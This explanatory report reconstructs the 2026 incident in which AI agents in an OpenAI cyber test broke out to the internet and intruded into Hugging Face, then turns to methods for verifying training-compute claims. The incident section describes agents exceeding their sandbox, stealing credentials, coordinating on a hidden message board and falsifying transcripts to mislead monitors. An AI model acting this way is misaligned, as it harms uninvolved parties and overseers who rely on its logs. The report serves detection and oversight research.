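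According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit software flaws. They had no direct internet access and got software packages from an internal server. They used flaws in that server to reach the internet, then searched Hugging Face for material about the test. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI was dealing with agents that had strayed from their task, while Hugging Face was dealing with an unknown intruder.

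The agents broke into servers that process datasets, not a GPU training cluster. But those servers ran under Kubernetes, and the investigators relied on many of the records that a training cluster also keeps, such as API logs and network flow records.

### When the attack began

The published start dates range from 7 to 11 July because they refer to different events. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside research organization METR, counts from 7 July, when OpenAI began launching the test runs. OpenAI counts from 8 July, when agents reached the internet. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's timeline, which begins on 9 July with the first action its investigators could recover.

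| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests after repairing the package server |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face recovered, on an outside server |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns internal data to the agents |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
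| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered |

The intrusion into Hugging Face itself therefore began on 11 July and lasted 57.6 hours (2.4 days). In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes a passage from Hugging Face's timeline that gives a similar length, "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure". Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected the length of the campaign after publication, so early news reports may give other figures.

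The outside server, which the agents used as their base, belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records differ by hours on when the agents gained root access there. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, gives the time as 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI's first confirmed root access is at 11:34. The earlier time is probably right, because Hugging Face retrieved logs from the server and OpenAI lists only what it could confirm.

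### What Hugging Face recorded

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the first alarm came from a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The system flagged the break-in by correlating several alerts.

The disclosure doesn't give an exact time for the detection. It was published on Thursday 16 July and says the detection happened "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to Saturday 11 July. Both could be right if the first alerts came on Saturday and nobody recognized an intrusion until Monday. The weekend may have caused some of the delay, since Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.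 In either case, detection took at most 2.4 days, because the security team had cut the agents off by then.

According to noze, several layers of monitoring produced signals during the attack, but their priority stayed too low for anyone to connect them in time. In a post for SANS, a security training organization, Rob Lee adds that each early probe was too minor to trigger a response. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem on the attack, which Hugging Face's team reviewed.

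Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Most of the detail came from the agents' own logs on the Modal server, some of which Hugging Face retrieved while fighting the intrusion. The investigators then matched these actions with logs from Hugging Face's data-processing servers, API and containers.

The retrieved logs added most of the actions counted on 9 and 10 July, which Hugging Face's own logs would have missed because the agents had not yet entered its systems. The investigators counted 4,914 actions on those two days, 28% of the total, and 7,677 on 11 July alone, about one every 11 seconds.

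Some of the evidence in the logs was unreadable because the agents had encoded their traffic. A plain text search found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys, and the investigators had to decode the traffic to find the rest. They first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but the models' safety filters rejected the attack data. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own servers. The company reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

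The records were good enough to limit the damage report:

- The agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.
- They had read an internal database but not changed it, and network flow logs ruled out a bulk copy.
- The fingerprints of published software packages matched the expected values, so the agents had evidently not altered them.

The logs were not good enough to show which servers were clean. According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell leftover test code from real rootkits.

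The main thing missing was the attacker's identity. On 16 July, Hugging Face still didn't know which AI model was behind the attack or who was running it.

### What OpenAI recorded

OpenAI's records start earlier and contain much more about the agents. The first known sign of trouble is a file that an agent wrote to the package server on 20 April. In May, agents began leaving each other messages there, and in July they set up a new message board after OpenAI rebuilt the server.

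METR examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the July board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and chains of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work). METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face, which wrote its summary without those transcripts, refers to "the agent" in the singular.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
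|---|---|---|
| Main records | Logs from the agents' outside base, matched with its own platform logs | Agents' transcripts, the message board and records from the package server |
| Amount | About 17,600 actions | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, in the set METR examined |
| Earliest relevant entry | 9 July | 20 April |
| Most useful for finding | Which systems, files and credentials the attacker reached | Which agents took part, on what task, and their stated reasons |
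| Main gap | Who the attacker was | Some of the activity, and a separate identity for each agent on the package server |

The two amounts can't be compared directly, because one counts actions and the other counts mostly messages. An agent could send 50 messages about the attack without accessing Hugging Face, or run commands that it never discussed.

Hugging Face and METR also drew different conclusions about motive from their different records. Hugging Face saw that the attacker had gone after test solutions and concluded that the aim was to steal them. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because the agents had already found a way to produce the answers but believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them.

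Transcripts contain a lot of evidence about agents' motives, but they aren't fully reliable. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 90 transcripts, roughly 7% of those it evaluated, by making it appear that they had run a different command. All the falsifications it saw were small. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. These findings could both be true if the graders and monitors read a separate copy that agents can't alter, and an investigator would want that copy.

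The transcripts were so long that METR also had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Its data was missing a small part of the activity.

Many of OpenAI's test runs used one shared credential on the package server until early July, so a log entry under that credential didn't identify which agent had used it. Shared storage accounts on a training cluster have the same problem.

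OpenAI's account doesn't include GPU readings, and they probably wouldn't have helped. The agents were running in a test that OpenAI had started, so its staff expected the GPUs to be busy.

### Why OpenAI identified its agents only on 20 July

OpenAI had several warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
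- On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find ones that respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff decided that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the package server unavailable, another alert led responders to an unauthorized account and signs of a compromise at administrator level. OpenAI rebuilt the server and blocked the flaws it had found. It then restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuild.

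In June and July, the alerts worked and the responders found real misconduct but underestimated it. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages in early July, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Its list of key events contains no alert between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face.

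Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July didn't immediately help, because it named no suspect. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI apparently had no reason yet to search its own test records for the attacker. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI.

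The decisive investigation began with an alert about a different break-in, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual API calls related to identities and access rights. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

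The investigation led OpenAI to an account on an outside storage service where agents had left files. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after an intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same storage account and the host name of OpenAI's package server. The two credentials, the account and the host name linked the two investigations.

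Much of the delay occurred because the agents had worked through public services and other people's accounts, so Hugging Face couldn't identify OpenAI just by looking up the attacker's address. The host name was a more direct clue. OpenAI could have searched for it at once if Hugging Face had shared it on 16 July, but it isn't clear that Hugging Face had found it by then.

OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its models as the source on 21 July, but most of its evidence appeared later. Forlini (2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts on 29 July in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. METR's study came out on 26 August.

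OpenAI now monitors agents' chains of thought during tests, using software that it claims would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents discussed their plans openly, but METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Alerts also only help if teams act on them, and the alert on 27 June led to no action. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

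### Stolen keys at NVIDIA and Amazon

Much less is known about an intrusion at Brev, NVIDIA's cloud platform for developers. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports unauthorized activity from 4 to 20 October. The intruders may have obtained the SSH keys that Brev sets up for access to customers' virtual machines. NVIDIA replaced the keys and told customers it had found no evidence of misuse. It didn't explain how the intruders got in or whether they reached customers' data or jobs, and the report doesn't mention how the intrusion was discovered.

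The value of NVIDIA's assurance depends on which logs it could search. A login with a stolen key looks valid, and the most direct record of it is in the log on the customer's machine, which the customer normally controls. NVIDIA could search its platform's logs and perhaps its network records, but a search of those alone could miss a login made directly to the customer's machine.

Linux's SSH server normally logs the time, source address and key fingerprint of each login. Customers could therefore look for themselves for logins with the old key from unfamiliar addresses between 4 October and the date NVIDIA replaced the key. Ideally, they would search a copy of the log that had been forwarded to another machine.

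The same article describes two cases of stolen computing power that the security company Wiz found. In both, intruders had credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs AI models for customers. Intruders sent about 800,000 requests in 30 hours with one key (7 a second) and about 1.7 million in 13 hours with another (36 a second). At list prices, the requests would have cost about $100,000 in total.

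Counting requests per key would expose this kind of theft quickly if the key's owner normally made only a few hundred requests a day. GPU readings would help little, because Amazon's GPUs were answering requests just as they do for paying customers. A thief who used a busy customer's key at a lower rate would be harder to notice by either method.

### Comparing detection times

Disclosed incidents are a biased sample because they exclude intrusions that nobody detected. If victims discovered half of all intrusions within ten days and never discovered the rest, every published case would have a detection time of ten days or less.

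These cases also left unusually many traces. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged 163 recovered actions an hour, and their earlier activity had knocked out a server. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers. Somebody who quietly copied one checkpoint would leave far fewer traces. The exposed GPU monitoring programs described earlier were discovered because an outside company searched for them.

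Victims also decide what to publish. None of these accounts gives the number of false alarms from the same monitoring, so the detection times can't show how accurate the alerts were. Four of the six rows below come from one chain of events at OpenAI and Hugging Face, so an average would be meaningless.

| Incident | Activity began | First signal | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents gain administrator rights on OpenAI's package server | 26 June | Port sweep alert on 27 June | About a day or less to the alert, 9 days until responders recognized the compromise |
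| Intrusion into Hugging Face, detected by Hugging Face | 11 July | Several correlated security alerts | At most 2.4 days |
| The same intrusion, traced by OpenAI to its own agents | 11 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | 9 days |
| Agents regain administrator rights at OpenAI | 13 July | Unusual identity-related API calls on 19 July | 6 days |
| NVIDIA Brev | 4 October | Not reported | 16 days, if NVIDIA detected the activity on the day it ended |
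| Two stolen Amazon Bedrock keys | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported, but intruders used the keys for 30 and 13 hours |

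## How can records support a claim about a training run?

An operator can support statements about its own work with many of the same records that investigators use after a break-in to work out what an intruder did. Suppose the operator of the example cluster announces that it used 2.5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model on a certain list of datasets, and that the model it now sells is the result. This statement contains three claims, which need different evidence.

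| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How much computation the run used | Scheduler records, the number and type of GPUs, power readings, the training program's log | What the GPUs were calculating |
| Which data and code the run used | Hashes of the data and code from before the run, the order of the data, the settings, and checkpoints to test them against | Whether the model on sale is the one from this run |
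| Whether these weights came from that run | An unbroken series of checkpoints from the random starting weights to the final model | Whether the operator also trained other models |

If everyone trusts the operator, ordinary records can support all three claims, with a hash of the final checkpoint to identify the weights. The main risks are then mistakes and records that the operator has already deleted. Someone who doubts the operator needs more evidence, because the operator could have invented all of these records.

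### Counting the computation

The operator's figure comes from a short calculation:

8,192 GPUs × 10^15 operations a second × 40% × 90 days × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses the rate of 10^15 for NVIDIA's H100 with 16-bit numbers. Newer GPUs are faster, and many GPUs run roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the operator has to state both the chip and the number format.

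The 40% is the share of this maximum rate that the job achieves. It differs from the "GPU utilization" that NVML reports, which can be 100% while the GPU does only 40% of the arithmetic it could do. Putting that 100% into the formula would give 6.4 × 10^25, which is 2.5 times the correct figure.

Smaller errors also change the total noticeably:

| Assumption | Operations | Difference from the first row |
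|---|---|---|
| 40% utilization, no idle time | 2.5 × 10^25 | |
| 35% utilization | 2.2 × 10^25 | 12.5% less |
| 45% utilization | 2.9 × 10^25 | 12.5% more |
| 40% utilization, GPUs idle 10% of the time | 2.3 × 10^25 | 10% less |
| 35% utilization, GPUs idle 10% of the time | 2.0 × 10^25 | 21% less |

Some idle time is unavoidable. The example cluster would have 360 interruptions in 90 days if one occurred every six hours. If each stopped the job for 20 minutes, the GPUs would be idle for 120 hours, or 5.6% of the run. After each restart, the GPUs also repeat the steps since the last checkpoint. This repetition adds operations without improving the final model, so the operator should say whether its total includes them.

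The size of the model gives a second estimate. For each token (a word or part of a word), training takes roughly six operations per parameter: two for the forward calculation and four for the backward one. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 4.2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. If the two estimates agree, a simple mistake is unlikely, but a dishonest operator could choose figures that make them agree.

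The errors would not matter for a rule that applied to runs above 10^25 operations, because every row of the table is well over that limit. They matter more when looking for a concealed run, which is much harder to find. Suppose the operator secretly trained a model on the 192 GPUs that it described as spares. At 40% utilization for 90 days, they would carry out 6.0 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than the 5.76 × 10^23 that Shavit's table gives for Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Changing the whole cluster's utilization by one percentage point would change its total by 6.4 × 10^23 operations, which is more than the entire concealed run.

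A comparison of totals would therefore miss the concealed run, so compute accounting works better GPU by GPU. The 192 spares have about 415,000 GPU-hours with no declared job, and their power readings should show whether they were idle. If they were busy, the operator has to explain what they were running.

### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

Shavit's proposal is meant for cases where the operator may be lying about its jobs. A government, for example, might want to confirm that nobody has broken a limit on large training runs. The proposal assumes that the operator would cheat only if it expected to go on looking honest. It works like this:

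1. At random moments, firmware on each GPU freezes the chip briefly and copies the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. A large model is spread over many GPUs, so each copy, or snapshot, contains only one slice of it.
2. The firmware hashes the snapshot. It keeps the hash on the chip, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The operator keeps a training transcript for every run, which includes the data in order, the settings, the code and regular checkpoints. It gives the verifier hashes of these.
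4. The verifier picks GPUs at random and inspects them, either in the data center or at a neutral site. She checks each serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
5. For every hash she finds, the operator has to produce a transcript that explains it. The two sides repeat parts of the training on a small cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection.
6. If the results match, they check the transcript against the rule, such as a limit on computation or a ban on certain data.

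Snapshots of the weights have to be taken at random times because an operator that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand. The chips also need physical inspection because someone with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its firmware protections, which usually leaves visible damage.

A verifier needs the training transcript to interpret a snapshot, because a slice of weights alone doesn't show how large the model is or how long it has trained. But it would probably be very hard to find a different, legitimate-looking run that ends in exactly the same weights. Shavit describes this claim as plausible and leaves a proof to later work.

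An operator could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short number, called a seed. The verifier can then generate the same weights and compare them with the run's starting weights.

The training time lost depends on how long each snapshot takes. In his calculations, Shavit assumes one snapshot per GPU every ten days. In the example cluster, that comes to 819 a day, or one every 105 seconds, and each one can stall the whole job because the GPUs work in lockstep. If a snapshot took one second, the job would lose about 1% of its time. At five seconds, it would lose almost 5%.

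Several practical problems remain unsolved. The firmware has to locate the weights in memory, and their location differs from program to program. Data center GPUs also do other work, such as climate modeling, which the firmware can't easily distinguish from training. Shavit therefore expects that some GPUs would have to be exempt, in which case the verifier could draw conclusions only about the rest. The paper describes a design and doesn't test it on real chips.

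### How many GPUs to inspect

Suppose that a fraction f of the GPUs carries evidence of a forbidden run. If the verifier picks one GPU at random, she misses the evidence with probability 1 − f. If she picks n GPUs at random, she misses it every time with probability (1 − f)^n. Her chance of finding it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the GPUs carry evidence, an inspector who checks 29 at random has at least a 95% chance of finding some, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.9^29, or just under 0.05. If only 1% carry evidence, the inspector needs to check 299. For small fractions, the number of inspections needed is roughly 3 divided by the fraction. The size of the cluster hardly matters, so 29 inspections would work as well for 800,000 GPUs as for 8,192 if the fraction is the same.

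If all 192 supposed spares had logged a snapshot, f would be 2.3%. Each logs one every ten days on average, so at first only some will have done so.

| Length of the concealed run | Share of the 192 GPUs with a snapshot | Share of all GPUs with evidence | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 63% | 1.5% | 201 |
| 90 days | Over 99.9% | 2.3% | 127 |

Shavit's formula combines the same two factors, the share of GPUs in the run and the chance that each has logged a snapshot. It also accounts for snapshots from early in a run, which don't prove that the run exceeded a size limit because the operator could have stopped there. The guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit.

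Large runs are much easier to find than small ones. By Shavit's estimate, a verifier checking an operator with 100,000 H100s would need about 13,300 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of Chinchilla within a month of its end. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, the verifier would need only 60.

These numbers depend on several assumptions:

- The verifier has a complete list of the operator's GPUs.
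- The operator can't predict which GPUs she will choose, or swap them before she arrives.
- The evidence lasts until the inspection.
- She recognizes the evidence whenever it is there. If she overlooks it half the time, she needs about twice as many inspections.
- She chooses each GPU separately. It would be more convenient to inspect whole servers, but all eight GPUs in a server usually work on the same job. If 10% of servers took part in the run, four servers would give her 32 GPUs but only a 34% chance of finding it.

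### Repeating part of a run

A snapshot is useful only if the verifier can tell a genuine transcript from a forged one. She could repeat the whole run, but that would occupy a cluster of the same size for another 90 days. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed repeating only parts of the run.

They had two uses in mind. A company whose model had been stolen could prove that it had done the training, and somebody who paid others to do part of the training could check their work. During training, the prover saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, hashes of the data and a list of the examples in each batch. The verifier then does the following:

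1. She checks statistically that the first set of weights looks random, as it should at the start of training.
2. She measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
3. In each pass through the data, she picks the segments with the largest movements, because shortcuts by a forger tend to produce unusually large jumps.
4. She loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, trains on the listed batches and compares her result with the next checkpoint.

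The check of the starting weights can be very sensitive. In tests with two image classifiers, it could distinguish the weights from random ones after an average of seven training steps for one model and a single step for the other.

The method adds little work for the operator, since large training jobs save checkpoints anyway. The verifier's work depends on how many segments she repeats. Suppose the 90-day run saves a checkpoint every hour, which divides it into 2,160 segments. If the operator had forged 10% of them, repeating 29 random segments would expose the forgery with 95% probability, by the same formula as for GPUs. This would take 29 hours on a similar cluster, or 1.3% of the original computation. To have the same chance of catching an operator that had forged 1%, she would have to repeat 299 segments, or 14% of the run.

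The checkpoints also require a lot of storage. For a model with one trillion parameters, 2,160 copies of the weights alone occupy 4.3 petabytes, and the optimizer state adds considerably more.

### Why two honest runs differ

Even if the operator is honest, the verifier's result won't match the checkpoint exactly. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

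A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change each time, depending on which part of the chip finishes first. This produces tiny differences in the result, which grow because each training step builds on the last one. Jia and colleagues measured this error for the image classifier ResNet-20, using the same starting weights, data order and settings each time. They compared it with the distance between two independently trained models.

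| What they repeated | Largest error, as a share of the distance between independent models |
|---|---|
| Single steps | 0.1% |
| The whole run of 78,000 steps | 96% |
| The whole run, with PyTorch's deterministic operations | 57% |

Repeating the full training run produced a model almost as far from the first as an unrelated one would be. PyTorch's deterministic operations force the GPU to work in a fixed order where possible. They reduced the difference between the two models, but made training much slower and lowered the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. For a larger classifier, ResNet-50, they didn't reduce the difference at all.

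The verifier repeats short segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint, so that rounding errors from earlier segments don't accumulate. She still has to decide how large a difference to accept between her results and the recorded ones. If her tolerance is too small, she will accuse honest operators, and if it is too large, a forger can get false records past her.

A recent remedy is to measure the tolerance instead of guessing it. In the method of Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, the verifier first trains her own model in the declared way, repeats parts of her own run and notes the largest error. She then accepts errors up to ten times as large in the run that she is checking. (They express each error as a share of the distance that the weights moved during the segment.)

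The tests used three kinds of small network and included some simulated cheats who skipped part of the training and filled the gap with copied records. The verifier repeated ten segments of each run.

| Share of the run that was fabricated | Runs that should escape detection, at most | Runs that escaped in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–47% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | None |

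The results are close to the theory, and most of the excess at 10% was probably chance. One forged run escaped for a different reason. The cheat had honestly computed 35 of the 50 steps in the segment that the verifier drew, so the error was only 0.58, below that network's tolerance of 0.65. Tolerances for the image classifiers ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, so some forgers could make large errors and still pass.

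Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fabricated runs without repeating any of the training. They recorded statistics at each training step, such as the loss and the size of the gradients, and trained three kinds of software to look for anomalies. None did much better than chance, because the fabricated runs used statistics copied from genuine training. A plausible training log is therefore weak evidence that the training took place.

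This method is demanding because the verifier has to do its own training run. The whole check takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again, although repeating the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. That is practical for a network with 500,000 parameters, the largest in the tests. For a trillion-parameter model, which is two million times as large, a verifier would have to find the tolerance from a much shorter reference run, and the tests don't show how well that would work.

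### Linking the segments to the model

Repeated segments show that some training took place, but they don't by themselves show that it produced the model on sale. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that under their protocol, a trainer could submit segments from one run and the final model from another. To prevent this, the verifier has to check that each segment ends with the weights from which the next one starts, and that the last segment ends with the published model. She needs only hashes for these comparisons, so they take almost no computation.

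The operator must also commit to all the segments before learning which ones the verifier will choose. In SciCheck's design, the trainer publishes one hash for all the checkpoints in each pass through the data, and a random draw then selects segments from that pass. The trainer can delete the other checkpoints afterward, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. However, a trainer who knows the total number of draws can tell when the last one is over and fabricate the rest of the run without risking a check. One solution is to draw each segment independently, so that a further draw is always possible.

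Random checks are unlikely to find a small change. If a trainer tampered with only one segment to plant a hidden behavior in the model, the checks in these tests would have had a 1.5% to 12% chance of drawing that segment. With 29 draws from 2,160 hourly segments, the chance would be 1.3%.

### Forged transcripts

Other researchers soon found ways to forge a proof-of-learning. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe two main kinds of attack in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In one, the forger chooses starting weights that pass the test for randomness but are already close to the final model. In the other, the forger designs training examples, or rearranges real ones, so that each step moves the weights in the direction the forger wants.

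A more basic objection is that Jia and colleagues wanted to stop forgers who hoped to spend less than the honest trainer had, but an operator concealing a forbidden run might willingly pay twice the cost of training to produce a convincing false transcript.

Choi and colleagues therefore pose a harder problem, which they call proof-of-training-data. The operator must prove that the model came from the declared dataset, and the proof must be reliable even if the operator is willing to spend heavily on a forgery. They suggest a combination of tests.

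The first method makes the starting weights and the order of the examples depend on the data. The operator hashes every example in the dataset, combines the hashes with a number of its choice and uses the result as the seed for the run. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the operator later changes one letter of one example, it gets a different seed and a completely different order. It also can't design examples to suit particular starting weights, because it has to fix all the examples before it knows those weights.

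The second test relies on the fact that a model temporarily remembers what it has just seen. The verifier calculates, for some of the examples in a segment:

memorization = average loss on examples the model has never seen − loss on this example

If the operator trained on those examples, memorization of them should be highest at the next checkpoint and then fade. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and in three published models with up to one billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

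The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the examples. Choi and colleagues estimate that the new tests add 1.3% to the compute used for the original training. In the 90-day run, that is about as much compute as repeating 29 hourly segments, but the tests cover every segment instead of a sample.

They tried four ways of cheating:

| Forgery | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another, to hide what happened before the join | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the data from before the join |
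| Filling such a jump with invented checkpoints | The invented checkpoints show no memory of the data they supposedly came from |
| Training on fewer examples than declared | Too many of the declared examples show little memorization |
| Training on extra, undeclared data | Larger movements of the weights, then a mismatch when the verifier repeats the segment |

Undeclared extra data is the hardest to detect and probably the most important for a verifier checking whether an operator used forbidden material. The memorization test can't reveal it, because the verifier doesn't have the extra examples to test. In the experiments, changes in the weights revealed a segment with 5% additional computer code. A modest amount of extra data in only a few segments would go undetected, as would most attempts to plant a hidden behavior.

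The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The training data doesn't exist before the run, so the operator can't hash it in advance. This is a serious gap because companies commonly use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training large language models.

Finally, the verifier needs the operator's data, weights and code, as well as hardware that can repeat a segment. Shavit's neutral cluster would protect these secrets, but somebody would have to build it with enough suitable GPUs. To reduce its size, Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier could ask the operator to repeat a doubtful segment on the operator's cluster with more frequent checkpoints, then pick one of the resulting shorter segments to check in the same way. After a few rounds, the remaining segment would be short enough to repeat on the verifier's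 own machines.

### Signing the record during training

All of these tests examine a run after it has finished. A system that the operator's researchers don't control can instead record the run as it happens. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training platform built to do this. The platform produces an "AI bill of materials", a signed list of everything that went into a model and came out of it.

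The user submits a model, a dataset and settings through a restricted interface. The platform trains the model in a locked-down container and hashes the input and output files. It then uses its own key to sign a list of the hashes, the software version and the measured resource use. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check whether a dataset or model matches the one on the list.

If the platform can be trusted, the signed list supports the second and third claims, because it links particular data to particular weights. Users can't run their own code on the platform, because they could use it to falsify the record, so they can train only a few approved types of model, for classification and regression. A laboratory that develops new training methods couldn't work under that restriction.

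The signed list took about 0.4 seconds to produce, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Vandendriessche and colleagues ran these tests on a single computer with one NVIDIA RTX 3060, a consumer GPU. The time stayed the same because they varied only the number of passes through the data, which doesn't change the size of the files. Hashing a two-terabyte checkpoint at one gigabyte a second would take 33 minutes, though many processors could share the work. Even half an hour is a small part of a 90-day run, so the restriction on users' code is a bigger obstacle than the added time.

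The platform's operator holds the signing key and could sign a false list. To reduce the need for trust, other projects rely on attestation by the hardware. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention three:

- Atlas records training steps from inside Intel's confidential virtual machines.
- Laminator uses protected hardware to certify facts about a model, including how somebody trained it.
- AICert uses a server's startup measurements to link the settings and the hashes of the data to the final weights. It works only for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, in a preset container.

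Hardware attestation could allow researchers to run their own code, because the record would include a measurement of that code. But the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and security researchers have repeatedly found leaks in such hardware. Vandendriessche and colleagues also note that AICert gives only a rough picture of what happens while the job runs.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

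In principle, a cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust either the platform or the chip. An operator would publish hashes of its data, code and final weights, along with a proof that running this code on this data produces these weights. The verifier could check the proof without repeating the training or seeing any of the data. Rounding differences would also be less of a problem, since nobody would have to reproduce the result on another machine.

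Creating such a proof takes a lot of computation. In 2023, Shavit and Choi et al. judged these methods too slow for large training runs, so they turned to tests that can catch many forgeries but offer no guarantee. Even if a proof took only ten times as much computation as the training, the example cluster would need 900 days to prove what it had done in 90. A proof is therefore more realistic for a small part of the record, such as a short segment the verifier chooses at random.

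## Can an outside verifier rely on an operator's records?

All the tests described so far start from a run the operator has declared. An operator that controls the hosts can start a job without the scheduler, stop the software that would have recorded it, and still hand over logs in which every hash and signature is valid. It can also leave servers off its list. Suppose the operator of the example cluster owns another 2,000 GPUs in a second building. A verifier who picks GPUs at random from the declared 8,192 will not inspect the others, however many she picks.

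*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written for the research organization RAND, divides the verifier's work into four questions. It is about agreements between rival countries, so it assumes that the operator may have a government's help.

1. Did the declared jobs happen as the operator described them?
2. Do those jobs comply with the rule?
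3. Did the declared clusters do anything else?
4. Are there clusters that nobody declared?

Repeating parts of a run helps answer the first question, and testing the finished model helps answer the second. Completeness depends on the last two. A dishonest operator will exploit whichever question the verifier answers worst. If the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the operator will hide a cluster. It could also split a forbidden run evenly between declared and hidden GPUs. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest checking each part against half the limit.

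### Counting chips and tracing their connections

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory to find undeclared clusters, instead of searching for secret data centers. Few factories make the chips, whereas a training run can be spread over many buildings. Inspectors would visit the declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. They could start immediately if the operator let them in.

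Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would each send a chip a request, and the chip would sign its reply with its private key. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the request being sent, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. But anyone who extracted the key could reply from anywhere.

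Small gaps in the chip count matter. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship up to two million H100s in 2024. If it shipped two million and inspectors lost track of 1% of them, the missing 20,000 chips would be enough for two clusters the size of the one in the example.

A chip count also doesn't show what the chips can do together. Two groups of 1,000 GPUs can easily train one large model if a fast network connects them, but not if each group has only a slow connection to the outside. So the verifier needs to know how the GPUs are connected as well as how many there are.

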